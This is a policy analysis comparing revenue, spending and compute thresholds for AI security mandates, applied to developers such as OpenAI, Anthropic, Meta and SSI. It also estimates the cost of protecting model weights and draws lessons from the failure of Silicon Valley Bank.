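*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from audited accounts that Zitron saw and that he says the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and its research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the same $34 billion total for 2025. Research and development makes up 56% of that total, which also includes marketing and the cost of serving customers, so a spending test that didn't define which spending counts could be wrong by a factor of almost two.

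OpenAI's revenue has since reached about $10 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report, from unnamed sources, that the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion for 2026.

Anthropic disclosed its finances in an S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports the same half-year figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least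 $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in those six months. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion over the same period does not indicate its spending, because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge that grew with the company's valuation.

Google's parent company and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which had $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025, according to R&D World. Under a test that counts affiliates' revenue, xAI is therefore a large company regardless of its own sales.

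Training compute is harder to establish. Outside analysts estimate that OpenAI and xAI have each trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic very probably has too, since its research spending over half a year would pay for 37 runs of that size at the earlier example's price of $159 million each. Google has the resources to have done the same. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its 2024 model Llama 3.1, but the totals for its newer models are unclear. Outside estimates for Mistral's largest 2024 model are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. SSI's compute is unknown.

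A university consortium with 1,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, running at 35% utilisation, would need 11 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and nine years to reach 10^26.

In the table, "likely" marks an inference from financial figures or outside estimates, and "unclear" means the deciding figure is not public. The SB 53 column shows the large tier, which New York and Illinois also use.

| Developer | 10^25 | 10^26 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large | ARI | Anthropic's test |
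|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Anthropic | In | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | In |
| Google | In | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | In |
| xAI | In | In | In | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in |
| Meta | In | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | In |
| Mistral | Likely in | Likely out | Likely out | Likely out | Likely out | Likely out | Unclear |
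| DeepSeek | Borderline | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Unclear |
| SSI | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Likely out | Out | Unclear | Unclear |
| University consortium | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |

### Who is always in, who is always out and who moves

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are covered or likely covered under every test. Whether a test uses revenue or spending makes no difference for them, because they exceed all the proposed figures many times over. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, and at that pace it takes in the states' annual $500 million threshold in under three days. The university consortium is not covered under any test, and its compute alone would be enough to exclude it.

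Meta's coverage depends on whether any of its newer models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is undisclosed. If one did, every test would cover Meta, because it has the revenue and research budget for any tier. If none did, Anthropic's test and the EU's presumption would still cover it, but the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not. Meta would then have no duty under American law to describe how it guards an unpublished model, despite having one of the largest AI budgets in the world.

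Mistral and DeepSeek fall below 10^26, so the American tests that use that compute threshold exclude them whatever their finances. Anthropic's test has a lower compute threshold, 10^25, so whether it would cover Mistral depends on Mistral's AI revenue and research budget. DeepSeek is borderline even at 10^25, though this matters little while it publishes its best weights.

SSI is the developer whose coverage depends on the financial conditions. If it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and spends $900 million a year, nearly all of it on training, SB 53 would put it in the lower tier, with no duty to describe its security. On the same assumptions, the FRONTIER Act would probably leave it out of both large tiers. ARI's test would cover SSI because the test requires only $100 million of training spending, but SSI would fall $100 million short of Anthropic's threshold. A laboratory spending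 $1.5 billion a year with no sales would also meet Anthropic's test, but would still fall outside the states' large tier and the FRONTIER Act's large tiers.

Among the listed developers above 10^26, the revenue condition removes only SSI, which has raised billions of dollars and may hold weights that a rival or a foreign state would want. That is too little benefit to justify an extra condition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft of the federal bill set a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", so SSI would have had no duties under that definition. The July text dropped that condition from the lowest tier.

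The table also changes quickly, and Anthropic's history shows how a revenue test lags. Had SB 53 applied in 2025, Anthropic would have stayed in the lower tier all year, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year and Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. If Opus 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, which Anthropic has not disclosed, then Anthropic was the kind of low-revenue frontier developer that defenders of the revenue test consider mostly theoretical.

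The spending tests would have done better. Adding Anthropic's revenue to its operating loss gives total operating costs of $3.4 billion for 2024. Research was very probably more than $1 billion of that, so Anthropic's own proposal, under which meeting the spending threshold alone is enough, would have covered the company in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act's large tier probably would have too, since Anthropic's revenue over 2023 and 2024 was $427 million, well above the $50 million threshold.

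Anthropic would have entered the FRONTIER Act's very large tier by a smaller margin. Its revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 adds up to $5.012 billion, $12 million above the tier's $5 billion condition. Slightly lower revenue in December would have delayed the requirement for a licensed assessor by a month or so at the company's rate of growth.

Some results would depend on untested definitions. Anthropic's proposal counts "AI-derived revenue" without defining it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX's AI business for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If rent from an AI company counts as AI-derived revenue, one week of that rent would exceed $500 million. A cloud company that trains a modest model above 10^25 FLOP could be covered the same way. Covering such a company may be sensible for a security mandate, since it also holds other developers'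 weights, but a legislature should make that choice deliberately.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes Anthropic's threshold as capturing a small number of firms, and the table is consistent with that. Even the broadest financial test here covers only five of the nine developers, plus up to three more depending on unpublished figures. Whether those three should be covered depends on how bad it is to include a firm that turns out not to need protection.

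### What protection costs a firm

The best-known estimates of what security requires are RAND's, which put the time needed at about a year for most of its urgent recommendations and perhaps five years for defences against the most capable states. No estimate of the money or staff needed for SL3, SL4 or SL5 is widely accepted, partly because companies keep their security budgets private and partly because much of the burden is slower work.

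Some costs grow in proportion to the developer's size. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring all of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 would cost about $1.2 billion. A laboratory a hundredth of the size would pay a hundredth as much, so the burden relative to size would be the same.

Other costs are nearly the same for every company. A company needs guards and security engineers at all hours, an isolated network and someone to vet staff, whether it holds one model or thirty. To illustrate the burden with invented figures, suppose SL3 takes 50 people at $300,000 a year each and $5 million a year for equipment, or $20 million a year in total, while SL4 takes 200 people at the same pay and $40 million a year for buildings and equipment, or $100 million a year.

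| Developer | Research spending per year | SL3 at $20 million | SL4 at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.18 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Laboratory with no sales | $1.5 billion | 1.3% | 7% |
| Company that pays for one run of 10^26 FLOP a year | $159 million | 13% | 63% |
| Low-cost laboratory | $133 million | 15% | 75% |

If the true costs were five times higher, OpenAI would pay 2.6% of its research budget for SL4, and the laboratory with no sales would pay a third of its research budget. The two smallest developers could not afford it. A research group of 50 people would also have to hire four security staff for every researcher, competing with much richer companies for the same specialists.

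So the objection that a mandate could crush a small firm is sound for SL4 and weak for SL3.

### Weighing the two errors

Missing a dangerous model costs the harm that a thief could do with it, multiplied by the chance that the missing protection lets a theft happen. Suppose that a developer's new model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, that SL4 would lower the chance of theft by 20 percentage points over the year, and that a theft of a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of damage. The expected saving is:

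0.2 × 0.2 × $2 billion = $80 million

That is less than the $100 million that SL4 costs, so on these numbers covering the developer would be a mistake. If the damage were $10 billion, the saving would be $400 million and covering the developer would be worthwhile. The laws' $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe is only a minimum, and nobody can say with confidence how far above it the damage from a stolen model might go. The result also depends on the chance of theft, which is just as hard to estimate.

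A legislature has more control over the other side of the sum. Suppose that the developer may drop the protection once tests clear its model, as under the EU's rebuttal procedure, and that clearance comes on day 91, when training and the developer's own tests end in the earlier example. Protection for 91 days costs about $25 million. The developer pays that if the model is harmless, which happens four times in five, and pays the full $100 million otherwise:

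0.8 × $25 million + 0.2 × $100 million = $40 million

Covering the developer is now worth it, although nothing about the model or the thief has changed. But this assumes the developer can stop paying on day 91, which isn't possible for a company that has built a guarded facility and hired 200 people.

### Tiers, phase-in and shared hosting

Tiers reduce the cost of including a developer by mistake, because the lowest tier requires less. The FRONTIER Act's tiers vary the paperwork and outside checks, and a security mandate could vary the protection the same way. It could require SL3 of every developer above a low compute threshold, and SL4 only of those whose models showed dangerous abilities in tests. In the invented figures, a firm wrongly included in the lowest tier would lose $20 million a year instead of $100 million. Anthropic's framework also calls for protection "scaled to the consequences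 of compromise", but it doesn't specify who decides what those consequences are.

The FRONTIER Act gives a newly covered firm a phase-in period of at least 90 days after it becomes a large developer, which is enough time to write a framework but far too little to build SL4. A longer period would be more realistic, but it would leave the weights exposed while the firm builds its security. A mandate can reduce this exposure by requiring the quick measures on the first day, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and adopting ASL-3's two-person approval and data limits. The isolated network and deeper staff vetting can follow over a year or two. Until they are ready, the developer could train and store its most capable models somewhere that already has both.

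That place could be a cloud provider's guarded facility. If running one costs $60 million a year and six laboratories share it equally, each pays $10 million a year. A laboratory can move out once its model passes its tests, so it pays a temporary rent for defences instead of a fixed cost, as the calculation above requires. A firm that crosses the threshold suddenly could also move in without waiting for a facility to be built.

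Developers already rent much of their compute. According to Zitron, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, more than half of its research budget for the year. He thinks most of that money went to training. If the cloud provider's data center is secure, part of the developer's security work is already done.

Renting can also make security worse. Tom's Hardware lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX's AI business, Nscale and Lambda among Anthropic's suppliers of computing capacity, on contracts that run as late as 2036. If a model runs at all six companies, each holds a copy of its weights, and a thief needs to breach only the least secure. Of these six, all but Nscale and Lambda also train competing models. Chips that keep weights encrypted during computation can limit what a host's staff see, but the developer still has to trust the hardware and check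 how the host has set it up.

A host can supply the building, the isolated network and the guards, but the tenant's own employees still log in and could misuse their accounts. The mandate would therefore have to specify in writing which duties belong to the tenant and which to the host. State law gives little to build on here. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers. A legislature that wanted to rely on hosting could return to that part of SB 1047 and certify facilities at a stated security level, so that a small developer would know that renting space in one satisfied most of its duty.

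A government that wants a low-revenue laboratory to resist foreign intelligence services could also pay for part of the shared facility, which would protect several developers at once. But a single building that holds six laboratories' weights is a better target than any one of those laboratories, so it would need stronger defences than each tenant would need alone, which would reduce the saving.

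### Silicon Valley Bank and a raised threshold

Congress has raised a regulatory threshold to spare medium-sized firms before, in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how far to apply the stricter rules to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose lighter requirements for most of that group.

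Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion at the end of 2021. It failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by vice chair Michael Barr, concluded that the lighter rules and a less assertive style of supervision had impeded the Fed's oversight of the bank. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, and at the end of 2022 it would have been about 9% short of the requirement. The requirement no longer applied in full, so the shortfall did not trigger a warning.

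The rules for larger banks came with transition periods, and the Federal Reserve would not have run its own stress test on Silicon Valley Bank until 2024, about three years after the bank passed $100 billion in assets. A phase-in designed for steady growth gave a fast-growing bank several years of lighter treatment. AI developers grow even faster; Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose twelvefold from 2024 to 2025. A mandate with long phase-in periods therefore needs the first-day measures described above.

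The raised threshold was only one cause. The review put the failures of the bank's own managers first. It also found that supervisors were slow to force the bank to fix problems they had identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review did not claim that the older rules would certainly have saved the bank. This matters for ARI's blueprint, which would have a standing team examine AI developers much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Covering a developer achieves little if the examiners do not act on what they find.

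The Federal Reserve had the power to apply stricter rules to a bank of this size but had used it sparingly. A regulator with the power to designate AI developers below the threshold could use that power sparingly too, especially if the political mood that raised the threshold also discourages designation.

The comparison with banks fails in several ways. A bank's assets are close to what its failure would put at risk, so an asset threshold measures roughly the right thing. A laboratory's revenue is almost no guide to what a thief could do with its model, and its compute and spending are only slightly better guides. Banks also report their assets every quarter in a standard form, whereas many of the compute figures in the table above are guesses.

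A bank failure is also easier to remedy than a theft of model weights. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was visible within hours, and two days after the bank failed, the government announced that all its depositors would get their money back. Officials could limit the damage to other banks over a weekend. A developer may not notice for months that someone has copied its weights, and no agency can make the copy disappear. The 2023 failure suggested that Congress might have set the banking threshold too high, but a similar mistake in a security mandate would be harder to recover from.
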